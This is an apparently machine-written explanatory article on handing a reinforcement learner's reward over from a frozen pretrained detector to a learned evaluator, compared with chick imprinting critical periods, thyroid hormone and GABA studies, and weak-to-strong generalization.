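# Using a frozen pretrained reward only early in learning, on the model of biological critical periods

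## What does it mean to use a built-in reward only early in learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score, called the reward. In a video game, the reward can be the points. For a simulated robot that has to stand up, an engineer can write a formula based on the height of its center of mass. Many tasks people want machines to do have no such formula. One alternative is to take the reward from a second neural network, trained earlier on large numbers of images and texts, whose internal settings, or weights, no longer change. This network acts as a detector and gives a reward when the scene in front of the learner resembles what the network learned to recognize.

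Some animals also begin life with detectors. A newly hatched chick approaches almost anything that looks roughly like a hen, and it soon learns the look of the particular thing it follows. Biologists use the term "sensitive period" for a stretch of development in which experience has an unusually strong effect, and "critical period" when the effect is largely irreversible afterwards. The proposal examined here applies the same sequence to a machine. A fixed detector guides the learner at first, and the learner then relies on judgments it has acquired itself.

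Engineers have made little use of such timetables. Justin Wood, who compares newborn chicks with machine-learning systems that receive the same input, said on the podcast Brain Inspired that critical periods are "almost non-existent in the AI or ML world". Wood expressed the hope that learning something and then shutting that learning down might provide a foundation for the next stage.

### Policy, reward and value

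For example, the makers of a household robot may want it to help the people it lives with. They cannot write a formula for helping, so they use a frozen image model that scores each camera frame by how well it matches the sentence "a robot helping a person". The score is high when the robot hands somebody a glass of water, but also when it hands one to a mannequin, because the two pictures look similar.

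The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks its next action from what its camera shows. Each action brings a reward, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Two kinds of network can evaluate how the robot is doing. A reward model scores a single state or action as it is now, while a value function estimates the total future reward expected from a state. When the robot is still in the kitchen filling the glass, a reward model for helping gives a low score because nobody has any water yet. A good value function gives a high score because the robot will soon bring someone the water. This difference matters later, when a learned network has to replace the detector.

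### How a frozen model yields a reward

The simplest recipe uses CLIP, a model from 2021 that consists of two encoders. One turns an image into a list of numbers, a vector, and the other turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training pulled the vectors of matching images and captions together and pushed mismatched ones apart. To get a reward, one encodes the task description once, encodes each new camera frame, and takes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

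reward = (sentence vector · image vector) / (length of sentence vector × length of image vector)

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid on this score alone, with one-sentence prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It succeeded 100% of the time on five of eight poses, including kneeling, the splits and the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips 64% of the time, and never managed to stand on one leg or cross its arms. One of the paper's authors was the only rater, so the percentages are slightly uncertain, but rating error does not explain the gap between 100% and 0%.

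A smaller experiment in the same paper bears more directly on the mannequin. It used a standard toy problem in which a car has to get to the top of a hill. Training on the CLIP reward failed with the usual plain drawing of the hill. When the researchers added realistic textures to the hill and the car, training succeeded at most of the settings they tried, although the task was the same. A detector reward measures appearance, so it is a good guide to the task only where appearance indicates success.

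Rocamonde and colleagues also refine the score with a second, neutral sentence ("a humanoid robot"). They partly project the image vector onto the line between the neutral sentence and the goal sentence, which discards features unrelated to the difference between the two sentences. This would probably not help the household robot, because a human outline is a large part of what separates "a robot" from "a robot helping a person", and the mannequin has that outline.

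Current systems are more elaborate but follow the same principle. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) specialize an open vision-language model with eight billion parameters on video from 24 datasets of robots and human hands at work. One version estimates how far a task has progressed, on a scale from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Its training labels are based on elapsed time, so a frame halfway through a recording is labeled as half done. The researchers then freeze the model and use it to reward a robot policy that has already learned from demonstrations. The progress reward raised the policy's success rate on unfamiliar simulated tasks. The model's estimates for single frames are rougher than that result suggests, falling within 0.2 of the time-based label on about 51% of test frames, compared with 42% for the same model before specialization. The labels are also approximate,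 since they count time a robot spends fumbling as progress.

Such a network is a frozen pretrained reward model, and both of these systems use it as the source of reward throughout reinforcement learning. Another response to a crude detector is to improve it while the policy is learning. In *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) describe rewards from image–text similarity as often noisy and unreliable, and they adjust a small add-on to the image encoder, about 0.2% of the model's parameters, during policy learning. No other source of reward replaces the adjusted detector. The adjustment uses known regularities and doesn't require correct rewards. For example, a pole that leans 15 degrees to the left should get the same reward as one that leans 15 degrees to the right. On a standard measure, the distance from the true reward fell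 from 0.43 to 0.28 for the pole-balancing model and from 0.30 to 0.26 for the model used to turn a cube in a robot hand.

### The handover as a formula

The proposal keeps the detector as it is and changes how much it counts:

total reward = w(t) × detector reward + (1 − w(t)) × learned evaluator's score

The weight w(t) on the built-in reward starts at 1 and falls toward 0 as training time t increases. The learned evaluator is whatever component the system trains to take over from the built-in reward, and the handover is the shift of influence from the reward to the evaluator. How fast w should fall, and whether it should follow a fixed schedule or depend on some test of readiness, is a separate question.

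Suppose the detector gives 0.9 both to helping a person and to helping a mannequin, while the evaluator has learned to tell them apart and gives 0.9 to the person and 0.1 to the mannequin. Helping the person earns 0.9 at every stage. Helping the mannequin earns 0.9 at the start, 0.5 when w has fallen to one half, and 0.18 when w is 0.1, so the robot has less and less incentive to do it. All the benefit of the handover comes from what the evaluator has learned that the detector could not supply. If the evaluator had merely copied the detector and also gave the mannequin 0.9, the total would be 0.9 whatever w is.

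The sum also assumes that both scores are on the same scale, which may not be true. Wu and colleagues trained three kinds of reward from the same base model, and even then they don't assume that the outputs are naturally comparable. If the robot's evaluator produced scores ten times larger than the detector's, it would dominate the sum long before w reached one half.

With a reward model as the evaluator, the formula works as written. A value function needs more care. It already counts all the future reward, so paying it out at every step would count the same future glass of water over and over. A designer would more sensibly pay the change in value from one step to the next, or let the robot simply choose actions that lead to states of high value. There is a further difficulty, visible in the system of Wu and colleagues, which has a learned value function V next to its frozen reward model.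 Its learning signal is

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state)

where r comes from the frozen model. V is a forecast of the detector's payments. Take the payments away and put nothing in their place, and V has only zeros left to forecast. A value function can carry the detector's influence forward for a time, but it does not by itself supply a new standard of what counts as helping.

### Three switches

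The weight w(t) governs the detector's influence on behavior and nothing else. It leaves open how the evaluator learns. Suppose that the evaluator is a network, and that training repeatedly nudges its weights so as to shrink an error:

size of nudge: η(t)

error to shrink: u(t) × (mismatch with the detector's score) + (mismatch with other evidence, such as people's corrections)

Here u(t) measures how much the detector still teaches the evaluator, and the learning rate η(t) measures how much the evaluator can still change, which is its plasticity. A closing "window" can refer to influence, teaching or plasticity, and the robot behaves differently in each case.

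If only the detector's direct influence on behavior ends, the detector stops rewarding the robot but keeps labeling every camera frame for the evaluator. Whenever the robot encounters the mannequin, these labels pull the evaluator back toward scoring the mannequin as a person, so the detector's mistake can still affect behavior indirectly.

If the detector stops teaching the evaluator but keeps rewarding the robot, the evaluator can learn from the family's corrections that mannequins do not count, without contrary labels from the detector. But the robot still receives the detector's reward for serving the mannequin, so it may keep doing it.

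If only plasticity closes, say after the first month, the evaluator stops changing but the detector keeps its share of the reward. If there was no mannequin in the house that month, the evaluator's score for one depends on how it happens to generalize, and neither human corrections nor the detector's labels can change that score later. Closing plasticity therefore also ends teaching in effect, whatever the value of u. Ending teaching doesn't close plasticity, because an evaluator can stop learning from the detector and continue learning from people for years.

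### Where the idea comes from

The proposal grew out of an exchange between Steven Byrnes and Jacob Cannell, who both write about the brain as a guide to AI, in the comments under Byrnes's forum post *Is RL involved in sensory processing?*. They were trying to explain how an animal's innate reactions become attached to rich concepts that its visual cortex has to learn after birth. Genes can build a simple detector, such as one that responds to three dark blobs arranged roughly like two eyes and a mouth, but they cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent which concept. Byrnes compared the problem to reading "person" off the tenth layer of a network with random starting weights.

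Cannell's answer was "proxy matching", where the proxy is the simple innate circuit. During a critical window, the brain finds the learned neurons whose firing matches the proxy's and connects the innate reaction to them. Cannell's main example was sexual attraction, which depends on more visual detail than a simple circuit could compute.

Byrnes restated this as a wiring diagram. The superior colliculus, a brainstem structure that gets input from the eyes, computes a signal called "Fits proxy?". Part of the amygdala uses that signal as the correct answer when training its own model, which takes in the cortex's high-level description of the scene and outputs a second signal, "Fits model?". Both signals go down to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where they can trigger the same innate reactions. Byrnes added two optional features. The trained model might stop updating after a critical period,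 which would close plasticity. "Fits proxy?" might also lose influence as the animal ages while "Fits model?" gains it, which is a falling w. Byrnes offered the scheme as one example among many variations, and the thread reports no experiment on it.

In this scheme the model learns to predict the proxy's output rather than learning from reward, for a reason given in the post. If a brain earned reward for looking at beautiful ocean scenes, and reward also trained its perception, it would drift toward perceiving everything as a beautiful ocean scene. Cannell thought this described a broken implementation, and pointed out that game-playing agents learn perception from reward without trouble. Byrnes replied that a video game's score comes from outside the agent, whereas human rewards depend partly on the brain's own learned interpretation, as when somebody is pleased by a report card. The same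 distinction applies to the formula. While w is 1, the household robot's reward comes from a network that its learning cannot change. As w falls, more of the reward comes from a part that learns, and if that part were trained on the total reward, it could raise the total by scoring everything high.

A machine also needs a proxy that people know how to compute. Cannell's essay *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* takes the brain's solution as a model for AI, and proposes improving on the brain's mechanisms of empathy and testing the results in simulated worlds. When asked where the proxy would come from, Cannell suggested reverse-engineering the brain's empathy circuits, or locating one AI's internal models of other agents and using them as the proxy for the next AI. Frozen image models are cruder candidates, but they already exist.

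Byrnes and Cannell disagreed about the handover. Byrnes considered it optional, and argued elsewhere in the thread that innate detectors feed the reward function throughout life, which would help explain why adults pay more for a river view and why ice cream tastes good although it is not especially good for them. Cannell held that once the learned representation exists, the brain should use it exclusively, because it should be "strictly superior" to the proxy. Cannell's reasons were that adults discriminate too well to be relying on the crude circuit and that young birds sometimes imprint on the wrong thing. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the claim of superiority. If a bird stays attached to the wrong object because its innate detector no longer has any influence, then that bird's learned representation is worse than the detector.

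## What do animals do when an imprinting window closes?

Chicks and ducklings can walk soon after hatching, and losing their mother is dangerous for them. They learn to recognize her through filial imprinting, which requires only time spent near a conspicuous object. The young bird afterwards prefers that object to others. The object is usually the hen in nature, but researchers have used rotating boxes, colored balls and stuffed birds in the laboratory.

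### A crude attraction and a detailed memory

*Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews the evidence for a two-process theory of imprinting. One process is a predisposition, an unlearned preference that makes a chick approach anything with certain features, especially the arrangement of eyes and mouth on a head. The other is learning, through which the chick remembers what the particular thing it approached looks like.

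The predisposition is crude. Chicks with no visual experience approach a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the presumed ancestor of the domestic chicken, but also a stuffed duck and even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. The review *When shapes are more than shapes* describes two-day-old chicks that preferred human faces to scrambled images with the same colors, even though they had never seen a face. Such errors may do little harm in nature. McCabe (2019), in *Visual Imprinting in Birds*, suggests that a broad preference can help a lone chick find a protective adult, provided that hens are more common than predators where it lives.

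Learning is much more precise than the predisposition. After four 50-minute sessions with one stuffed jungle fowl, chicks preferred it to another with similar plumage. They lost this ability when researchers removed a small region of the forebrain, the intermediate and medial mesopallium (IMM), before training. Damage to the IMM also eliminated learned preferences for colored boxes, but it only weakened preferences for a stuffed fowl. The nerve poison DSP4 likewise impairs imprinting and leaves the predisposition intact. Since the predisposition persists when learning is impaired, the two probably rely on different brain mechanisms.

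Serizawa, Aoki and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*, recorded how chicks' behavior changed during training. In each of two one-hour sessions, they looped a 20-second film in which a yellow object appeared, stood still for four seconds, turned and made sounds for six, and stood still again for two. At first, a typical chick ran toward the object only while it was moving. In the second session, the chick also ran toward the still object. The more a chick responded to the still object, the more strongly it later preferred the yellow object to a blue one.

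This resembles the start of a handover, because the learned object comes to attract the chick without movement, the built-in cue that first made it attractive. But movement still attracted the chick too, and the experiment does not show that its influence declined.

### Some attractions fade without being replaced

Other experiments do show a built-in cue losing influence. In *A transient time window for early predispositions in newborn chicks*, Versace, Ragusa and Vallortigara (2019) hatched chicks of three breeds in darkness and kept them there until the test. Each chick then stood in a running wheel between two screens. One screen showed a red disk moving at constant speed, and the other showed a red disk that abruptly sped up and slowed down, as an animal might.

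Within a day of hatching, chicks directed an average of 59% of their running toward the disk that changed speed. Three days after hatching, the average was 49%, which is no different from chance. The older chicks ran more overall, so a drop in activity does not explain the change. They had seen nothing before the test, which rules out visual experience as the cause and suggests that maturation caused the change.

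The next question was what controls the timing. Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues (2021), in *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, suspected the active thyroid hormone T3, whose level in a chick's brain peaks around hatching and falls within a few days. They used 190 chicks, again without visual experience. Each chick spent ten minutes in a white corridor with a screen at either end, one showing a red circle at constant speed and the other a red circle that changed speed. The score was

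time near the circle that changed speed / time near either circle × 100

so that 50% meant no preference. An hour before the test, some chicks on day 1 received iopanoic acid, which inhibits the enzyme that produces T3. Some chicks on day 3 received T3 itself. Control chicks received injections of the same fluid without the drug or the hormone. The effect sizes below give the distance from chance in standard deviations, regardless of direction.

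| Chicks | Preference | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1, no injection | Changing speed | 0.44 |
| Day 3, no injection | None | 0.08 |
| Day 1, control injection | Changing speed | 1.01 |
| Day 1, T3 production blocked | None | 0.14 |
| Day 3, control injection, females | Constant speed | 1.0 |
| Day 3, T3, females | Changing speed | 0.63 |
| Day 3, control injection, males | None | 0.47 |
| Day 3, T3, males | None | 0.53 |

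It is fairly clear that the preference does not appear on day 1 without T3. The results for day 3 are harder to interpret. Added T3 restored the preference only in females, and the group had just 14 birds. The control injection itself made females prefer the circle moving at constant speed. Lorenzi and colleagues suggest that the needle frightened these females and that they avoided the more lifelike object. If so, part of the difference between the two groups of females comes from fear in the controls. Males may have reacted differently because they tend to explore unfamiliar things at this age, or because less of the hormone reached their brains. About 47% of the chicks never left the starting area and were excluded from the analysis, so the results apply only to the more active half.

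Both studies concern influence, the weight w(t) that a detector has in behavior. They are the closest animal counterpart to a built-in reward that fades. They show that a detector's influence can fade without a learned replacement, since the chicks had lived in darkness and had learned no object that could take over. As Versace and colleagues point out, the chicks were also still young enough to imprint, so a cue's influence can end while plasticity remains high.

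By contrast, learning seems to bring out chicks' built-in preference for lifelike movement rather than replace it. Miura, Aoki and colleagues (2018), in *Thyroid Hormone Sensitizes the Imprinting-Associated Induction of Biological Motion Preference*, trained chicks with a rotating red toy, then let them choose between two animations made of points of light, one of a walking chick and one of a shape moving in a straight line. Among chicks with high levels of the thyroid hormone T3, those that had imprinted more strongly on the toy tended to have a stronger preference for the walking chick. Blocking T3 on day 1 reduced both imprinting and the preference for the walking chick. Adding T3 on day 4 clearly improved imprinting, but the increase in the preference for the walking chick was not statistically significant.

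The attraction to hens fits the analogy least well. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) trained day-old chicks for three 40-minute sessions with either a stuffed jungle fowl or an illuminated red box. Ten minutes after training, the preference for the box was stronger than the preference for the fowl. By the next day, the preference for the box had fallen to the level of the preference for the fowl, which had held steady.

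The researchers then showed some of the chicks the other object for 40 minutes, which weakened the original preference in both groups. A day later, chicks trained first on the fowl preferred it again (a score of 67%), but those trained first on the box had no preference (48%). Cherepov and colleagues think that a predisposition toward natural objects was still developing and gradually overcame the learned preference for the box. A general taste for novelty would explain the results less well, because it should also have drawn chicks away from the fowl.

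Lorenzi and colleagues cite an older experiment with a contrary result, in which chicks without visual experience lost their preference for a hen's head by day 3. The chicks trained with the box had seen objects and run in wheels, and such activity can strengthen the predisposition, which may account for the difference. In any case, built-in attractions do not all fade on the same schedule. Cannell argues that a learned representation should take over completely, since birds sometimes imprint on the wrong thing. The chicks trained with the box had done so, but a predisposition that still had influence seems to have loosened their attachment.

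### What closes the imprinting window

The imprinting window is the period during which a chick can form a new attachment. Biologists have built evolutionary models of why such windows close, but the experiments on chicks mainly address how they close. The experiments point to development, hormones, brain chemistry and imprinting itself as causes.

In laboratory chicks, the imprinting window usually lasts from hatching to day 3. Development clearly plays a role in opening the window. In ducklings, for example, sensitivity to an imprinting object depends strongly on the time since the embryo began to develop. Development's role in closing the window is less certain, according to McCabe's 2019 review.

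The thyroid hormone T3 can reopen the imprinting window in chicks, and other treatments reopen certain windows in mammals. *GABA-A and GABA-B Receptors in Filial Imprinting* (Aoki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2018) reports that imprinting training makes T3 flow rapidly into the brain, and that an injection of T3 lets chicks imprint on day 4 or day 6. Thyroid hormones no longer work after about ten days. They also matter before hatching. When Serizawa and colleagues briefly suppressed thyroid hormone just before hatching, the chicks approached the yellow object normally in the first session but lost interest during the second, although their hormone levels had recovered by then.

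Aoki and colleagues also studied GABA, the brain's main inhibitory messenger, which acts through two types of receptor. Between day 1 and day 5, GABA-B receptors became less common in the chicks' forebrains and GABA-A receptors more common, so the team tested whether GABA-B receptors help open the window and GABA-A receptors help close it. On day 1, blocking GABA-B receptors or activating GABA-A receptors suppressed imprinting. On day 4, activating GABA-B receptors or blocking GABA-A receptors allowed chicks to imprint without added T3. Because the drugs changed imprinting in both directions, these results are much stronger evidence for a causal role than the receptor counts alone.

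The behavioral effect of T3 is well supported, but how T3 produces it remains uncertain. In *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone*, Saheki, Aoki and colleagues (2022) found that T3 strengthened inhibition through GABA-A receptors in slices of chick brain. They had expected T3 to make the IMM more active, and these receptors seem to hinder imprinting in living chicks.

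These experiments concern plasticity, the learning rate η(t). T3 also affects the attraction to changing speed, so one hormone acts on both plasticity and influence. Lorenzi and colleagues argue that this makes sense because renewed plasticity would be of little use to a chick that was not also drawn to suitable things to learn about. However, the two cannot be very closely linked, since the attraction fades while the window is still open.

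Imprinting can also close its own window, and biologists call such a period self-terminating. A chick that has become attached to one object avoids unfamiliar ones, so it doesn't spend enough time with them to form another attachment. If no suitable object is available, the window can stay open for a few more days. According to the book chapter *Imprinting and Attachment*, enforced contact with something new can wear down the avoidance until the bird develops a new preference.

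A window that closes through avoidance does not correspond exactly to any of the three switches. The learning rate can stay high, but the animal no longer encounters the evidence that would change its learned judgment. Similarly, if a household robot's evaluator gave low scores to unfamiliar rooms, the robot could stay out of them and never gather the evidence needed to check those scores.

A learning network can also close its own window, without a separate clock. McCabe describes a simulation of the chick's visual system in which a connection grows stronger whenever the neurons at both ends are active together. The model predicts a sensitive period that ends once learning has progressed far enough. It also predicts that a second object can partly reverse the preference for the first, and that the network still recognizes the first object afterwards.

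### Learning continues after the window

Experiments with real chicks agree with those predictions. In one, researchers imprinted chicks on a green or a blue ball and later gave them the ball of the other color. The chicks strongly preferred the first ball at first, but after long exposure to the second they came to prefer it. Another team found the same reversal, then isolated the chicks for three days, after which the original preference returned. In a further experiment with two very different objects, this happened whichever object came first. Chicks can also imprint on a third object after the second.

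The closing of the window therefore mostly changes what a chick seeks out, and its ability to learn lasts longer. Imprinting may even preserve that ability. Unimprinted chicks normally cannot imprint on days 4 to 6, but Saheki and colleagues report that chicks imprinted on day 1 can still learn an object of a new color at that age. In *Perihatch surge of thyroid hormone drives cognitive flexibility in newborn chicks* (2024), imprinted chicks also did better than unimprinted ones when a task required them to switch or reverse what they had learned. An injection of T3 gave unimprinted chicks similar flexibility. An early attachment can thus make a chick avoid new objects while keeping it better able to learn about them.

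A preference can also seem fully formed while it is still easy to weaken. In an experiment described in McCabe's 2026 review, chicks were trained on a rotating red box or a rotating blue cylinder for either 15 or 60 minutes while a recording of a hen's call played. The next day, half the chicks in each group spent 30 minutes with the other object, in silence. Among chicks that did not see the other object, those with 15 minutes of training preferred their original object about as strongly as those with 60. Exposure to the other object significantly reduced the preference after 15 minutes of training but not after 60.

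The longer training had made the attachment harder to change, but an ordinary preference test did not reveal this. An engineer who tested only a learner's current preference could likewise withdraw the detector while that preference was still easy to overturn.

Part of the strengthening happens after training has ended. In another experiment, chicks that could rest between 5 and 11 hours after the start of training averaged a preference score of 84.8 at the end, where 50 means no preference. Chicks whose rest the researchers disturbed during those hours averaged 56.2, even though they could rest later. The preference therefore depended on rest in the hours after exposure as well as on the amount of exposure.

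### The human parallel

Work on chicks led researchers to look for similar processes in babies. They proposed that a newborn has a built-in tendency to attend to faces, called Conspec, and a separate process, called Conlern, for learning about a face once the baby is attending to it. Conspec corresponds to the chick's predisposition and Conlern to imprinting.

The parallel extends to timing. During their first month, infants look more at a simple face-like pattern than at the same elements rearranged, but at three and five months they no longer do. One hypothesis is that voluntary control of attention replaces an early reflex. The built-in cue would then lose its influence over where infants look, but this would not mean that older infants have lost interest in real faces, which they have learned a great deal about by then.

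The human evidence cannot establish what causes the change. Researchers can separate maturation from visual experience in chicks by raising them in darkness, but they cannot do this with babies, who see faces from their first day. The chick experiments make maturation a plausible explanation, though babies could also lose interest in a crude drawing because they have seen real faces.

### Is imprinting reward learning?

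Biologists usually define imprinting as learning that does not need a reward, unlike the proposal for machines, which uses one. In *A systematic review of methodologies for studying behavioral imprinting*, Kacelnik describes imprinting as acquiring a preference through perceptual exposure during a critical period, "without substantial external reinforcement". The review covers 192 experiments, mostly on filial imprinting in birds that can walk soon after hatching. Kacelnik also questions whether all forms of imprinting are the same kind of learning, so findings from chicks may not apply to every form.

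Imprinting does involve some reward. A real hen provides warmth and contact, which can encourage a chick to stay close. The sight of an imprinting object can also act as a reward. In an experiment described in McCabe's 2019 review, researchers exposed chicks to a red or a yellow object, then let them press a pedal to see an object of either color. After 15 minutes of exposure, the chicks pressed to see the new color. After 30 minutes this preference was weaker, and after 60 minutes they chose the familiar color. The early interest in novelty may help a chick learn what its mother looks like from several angles.

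The chicks pressed the pedal because it let them see the object, and in that sense they learned from reward. But they had become familiar with the object through exposure alone. In machine learning terms, exposure builds something like a reward model, which can then reward other behavior. In reinforcement learning with a frozen image model, the reward exists from the start and the system learns which actions obtain it.

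It also differs from the scheme that Byrnes and Cannell discussed, in which a learned model tries to reproduce the output of an innate detector. That scheme would be a form of teaching, which u(t) weights. None of these experiments shows that a chick's learned recognition works this way. The predisposition seems to contribute mainly by bringing the chick close to certain objects, and the chick then learns what it finds there. When the predisposition fades, this guidance ends, even if the chick can still learn.

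A household robot built on this principle would use its image model to choose which scenes to watch, and its evaluator would learn to favor whatever appeared most often in those scenes. If the robot spent its first weeks beside the mannequin, the evaluator might learn to tell that mannequin from all others and still prefer it to a person.

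## How can a learned judgment take over from a crude detector?

In the scheme that Byrnes and Cannell discussed, a second network learns to reproduce the detector's output. The second network can be much better than the detector, but it avoids only certain kinds of the detector's faults.

### Label, predict, act

In the household robot, the frozen image model first labels each camera frame by whether it detects a person. A second network, the student, learns to predict these labels from everything the robot has learned to perceive, including sound, movement and whether a figure ever answers. The student's prediction then replaces the image model's output as the reward. Because the student scores one moment at a time, it is a reward model rather than a value function.

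According to an article in the magazine Asterisk, Byrnes imagines that circuits he calls Thought Assessors carry out the second step in the brain by learning to predict innate reactions. They start with input from many neurons in the brain's learning areas, keep the connections that improve the prediction and weaken the rest. The article also describes a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how infants might learn to recognize hands. The model's built-in cue is that one thing makes another move, and it labels the thing that causes the movement as a hand. Once the model recognizes hands, it can work out where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to turn toward hands.

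### Which mistakes does the student learn?

Suppose 20% of the scenes the robot sees contain a person. The detector fires at 90% of these scenes and at 10% of the others. In 1,000 scenes, it fires at 180 that contain a person and 80 that don't, so only 180 of its 260 alarms, or 69%, are right.

The student learns only from these labels. Training minimizes the average squared difference between its predictions and the labels, so the best prediction for any kind of scene is the share of such scenes at which the detector fires. With enough data, the student predicts 90% for scenes with people and 10% for scenes without. If the robot takes any prediction above 50% to mean that a person is present, it sorts all 1,000 scenes correctly.

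This works even where the student cannot be certain. If a kind of scene, such as a shape behind frosted glass, contains a person with probability p, the detector's firing rate for it is

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

which exceeds 50% exactly when p does. The cut belongs at 50% because both error rates are 10%. If the detector fired at 40% of people and 5% of other scenes, the student's predictions would never reach 50%, and an engineer would need some correctly labeled scenes to find a better cut. A reward does not need a cut, since 40% for helping a person is still more than 5% for helping nobody.

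Averaging out the errors takes repetition. If the robot meets a kind of scene only once, the single label is wrong 10% of the time, whereas the majority of three labels is wrong about 3% of the time. The errors must also be random, meaning unrelated to anything the student can perceive. Mannequins break this condition. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 scenes contain a mannequin and that the detector fires at every one:

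| Scene contains | Scenes | Detector fires | Student predicts | Student's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 200 | 180 | 90% | Person |
| A mannequin | 20 | 20 | 100% | Person |
| Neither | 780 | 78 | 10% | No person |

The student now classifies 98% of the scenes correctly, compared with 88% for the detector, but it misclassifies every mannequin. If its prediction is used directly as the reward, helping a mannequin earns slightly more than helping a person. More data of the same kind would not change this. An engineer who checked only overall accuracy would consider the handover a success.

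Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested both kinds of error on a set of science questions, using simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. When they created wrong labels by flipping correct ones at random, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels. It became only slightly more accurate than its labels when they came from a weaker classifier of the same accuracy, which used some of the student's own features and so made errors the student could reproduce.

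*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives the exact condition for a simple class of learners. The student's squared error equals the error it would have with perfect labels plus the part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

A systematic error in the detector can be harmless. If glare on the lens sets off the detector but the student's features discard glare, the student cannot learn that mistake. Mannequins that set off the detector are a harder problem. A student that cannot tell them from people will give both similar scores, while one that can tell them apart can also learn that the detector fires at both. Richer features allow the student to separate people from mannequins, but training on the detector's labels alone does not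 teach it to do so.

### Rejecting what looks unfamiliar

Cannell also worried about noisy labels. The exchange with Byrnes includes Cannell's example of a crude cat detector labeling a set of images, about 20% of which show cats. Cannell doubted that training on those labels alone could produce a much better detector. The calculation above partly resolves this worry, because random errors do little harm when there is enough data. Cannell's remedy is more useful against lookalikes.

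The remedy relies on a generative model, a network that has learned what the world normally looks like well enough to produce typical examples. The learned recognizer should respond only if it predicts that the detector will fire and if the generative model also measures the scene as close to the examples from the critical period. Cannell expected such a recognizer to reject dogs and stuffed animals that appear later, even if they trigger the detector.

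The remedy could work well if the family buys a mannequin after the robot's first month. The student predicts that the detector will fire, but the mannequin never moves or speaks, so it is unlike the people the robot has met. A mannequin that stood in the hall from the first day would already be familiar and would pass both tests. The remedy therefore depends on lookalikes being rare while the recognizer is learning.

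It also assumes that real cases are typical. If nobody in the house used a wheelchair during the first month, the robot might reject the first visitor who does. Closeness also has to depend on the right features. A generative model that gives most weight to backgrounds could place a mannequin in the familiar kitchen closer to the early examples than a person in snow. Cannell suggested that evolution could have adjusted the innate detector to work well with the brain's generative model, but a robot's designers would have to make that adjustment themselves.

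A related method has some experimental support. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied image classifiers in which a weaker model, the teacher, labels images for a stronger student. The images contain misleading regularities. In one collection, most water birds appear against water, so a classifier can rely on the background instead of the bird. After ordinary training on the teacher's labels, they retrained the student only on the images it was most confident about, using an objective less sensitive to wrong labels.

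Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons, and the mean relative improvement on each of four datasets was between 4% and 12%. When the teacher was trained on unbalanced data and the student's images were balanced, the confident subset tended to leave out unusual cases, such as water birds on land. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of bird images still improved by 21% in relative terms across the settings tested, so dropping doubtful examples does not have to harm the groups they come from.

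The ordinary method, without retraining, worked best when unusual cases were about as common in the student's images as in the teacher's training data. With a biased teacher, making the student's images more balanced reduced the student's advantage. A detector trained on photographs with few mannequins might likewise be a poor teacher in a dressmaker's house.

### Learning only when the cue is present

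A detector can also err by failing to fire. If somebody calls to the robot from the next room, they are not in the camera's view, and the label is usually "no person". Suppose nine in ten of the robot's encounters with a family member happen out of sight. The detector fires at 90% of the visible encounters and, by mistake, at 10% of the hidden ones, so it fires at 18% of all encounters. A student trained on all of them would learn to respond only weakly to people behind a wall.

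People care about friends even when those friends are far away. Byrnes's essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) proposes an explanation. The brainstem has built-in detectors for faces, voices and human touch, and a learned person-detector updates only when they fire. The rest of the time its learning rate is zero, but it still responds to whatever it has learned to recognize, including the thought of somebody suffering. On this account, people learn compassion around others and keep it when they are alone.

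In the earlier formula, plasticity, η(t), therefore turns on and off from moment to moment, instead of turning off once at the end of a critical period. The gate protects the learned judgment against a process like extinction, in which a learned behavior fades after its reward stops.

Taken literally, however, the rule means that the student updates only when the detector fires, so every label it gets is "person". It can then fit them all by answering "person" to everything. Byrnes describes the account as simplified, and the fuller version in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* largely avoids this problem. In that version, the student updates while the brain attends to what the eyes are seeing, whether or not a person is in view, so it gets examples with and without people. While the brain is remembering or imagining, the student responds but does not update.

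Attention also ties the label to the right thought. Byrnes gives the example of someone daydreaming about a singer when a spider runs past. Without a shift of attention, the brain might connect its alarm with the singer. An involuntary reflex replaces the daydream with the spider, so the circuit learns from the spider instead. For the robot, the equivalent would be to update the student on live camera frames, not on scenes the robot simulates while planning. A voice from the next room is harder to handle, because the camera is still running while the robot listens. The gate would have to treat such moments like imagined ones, perhaps by closing whenever the robot attends to a voice from elsewhere.

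The mannequin looks enough like a person to set off the built-in cue, so the gate is open in both versions and the student learns the mistake.

The last step of Byrnes's scheme adds another risk because it lets the learned circuit's output trigger the innate reaction by itself. News of an unseen spider can then frighten someone. But if the idea of a spider is enough to cause alarm, nothing in the brain signals that garden spiders are harmless, and the fear can survive thousands of harmless encounters. A robot's designers could lessen this risk by training the student only on the detector's own output, never on a reaction that the student helped to produce.

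All this is a hypothesis about the brain. Asterisk finds some support for it in neuroscience but describes its details as far from validated.

### Students that outperform their supervisors

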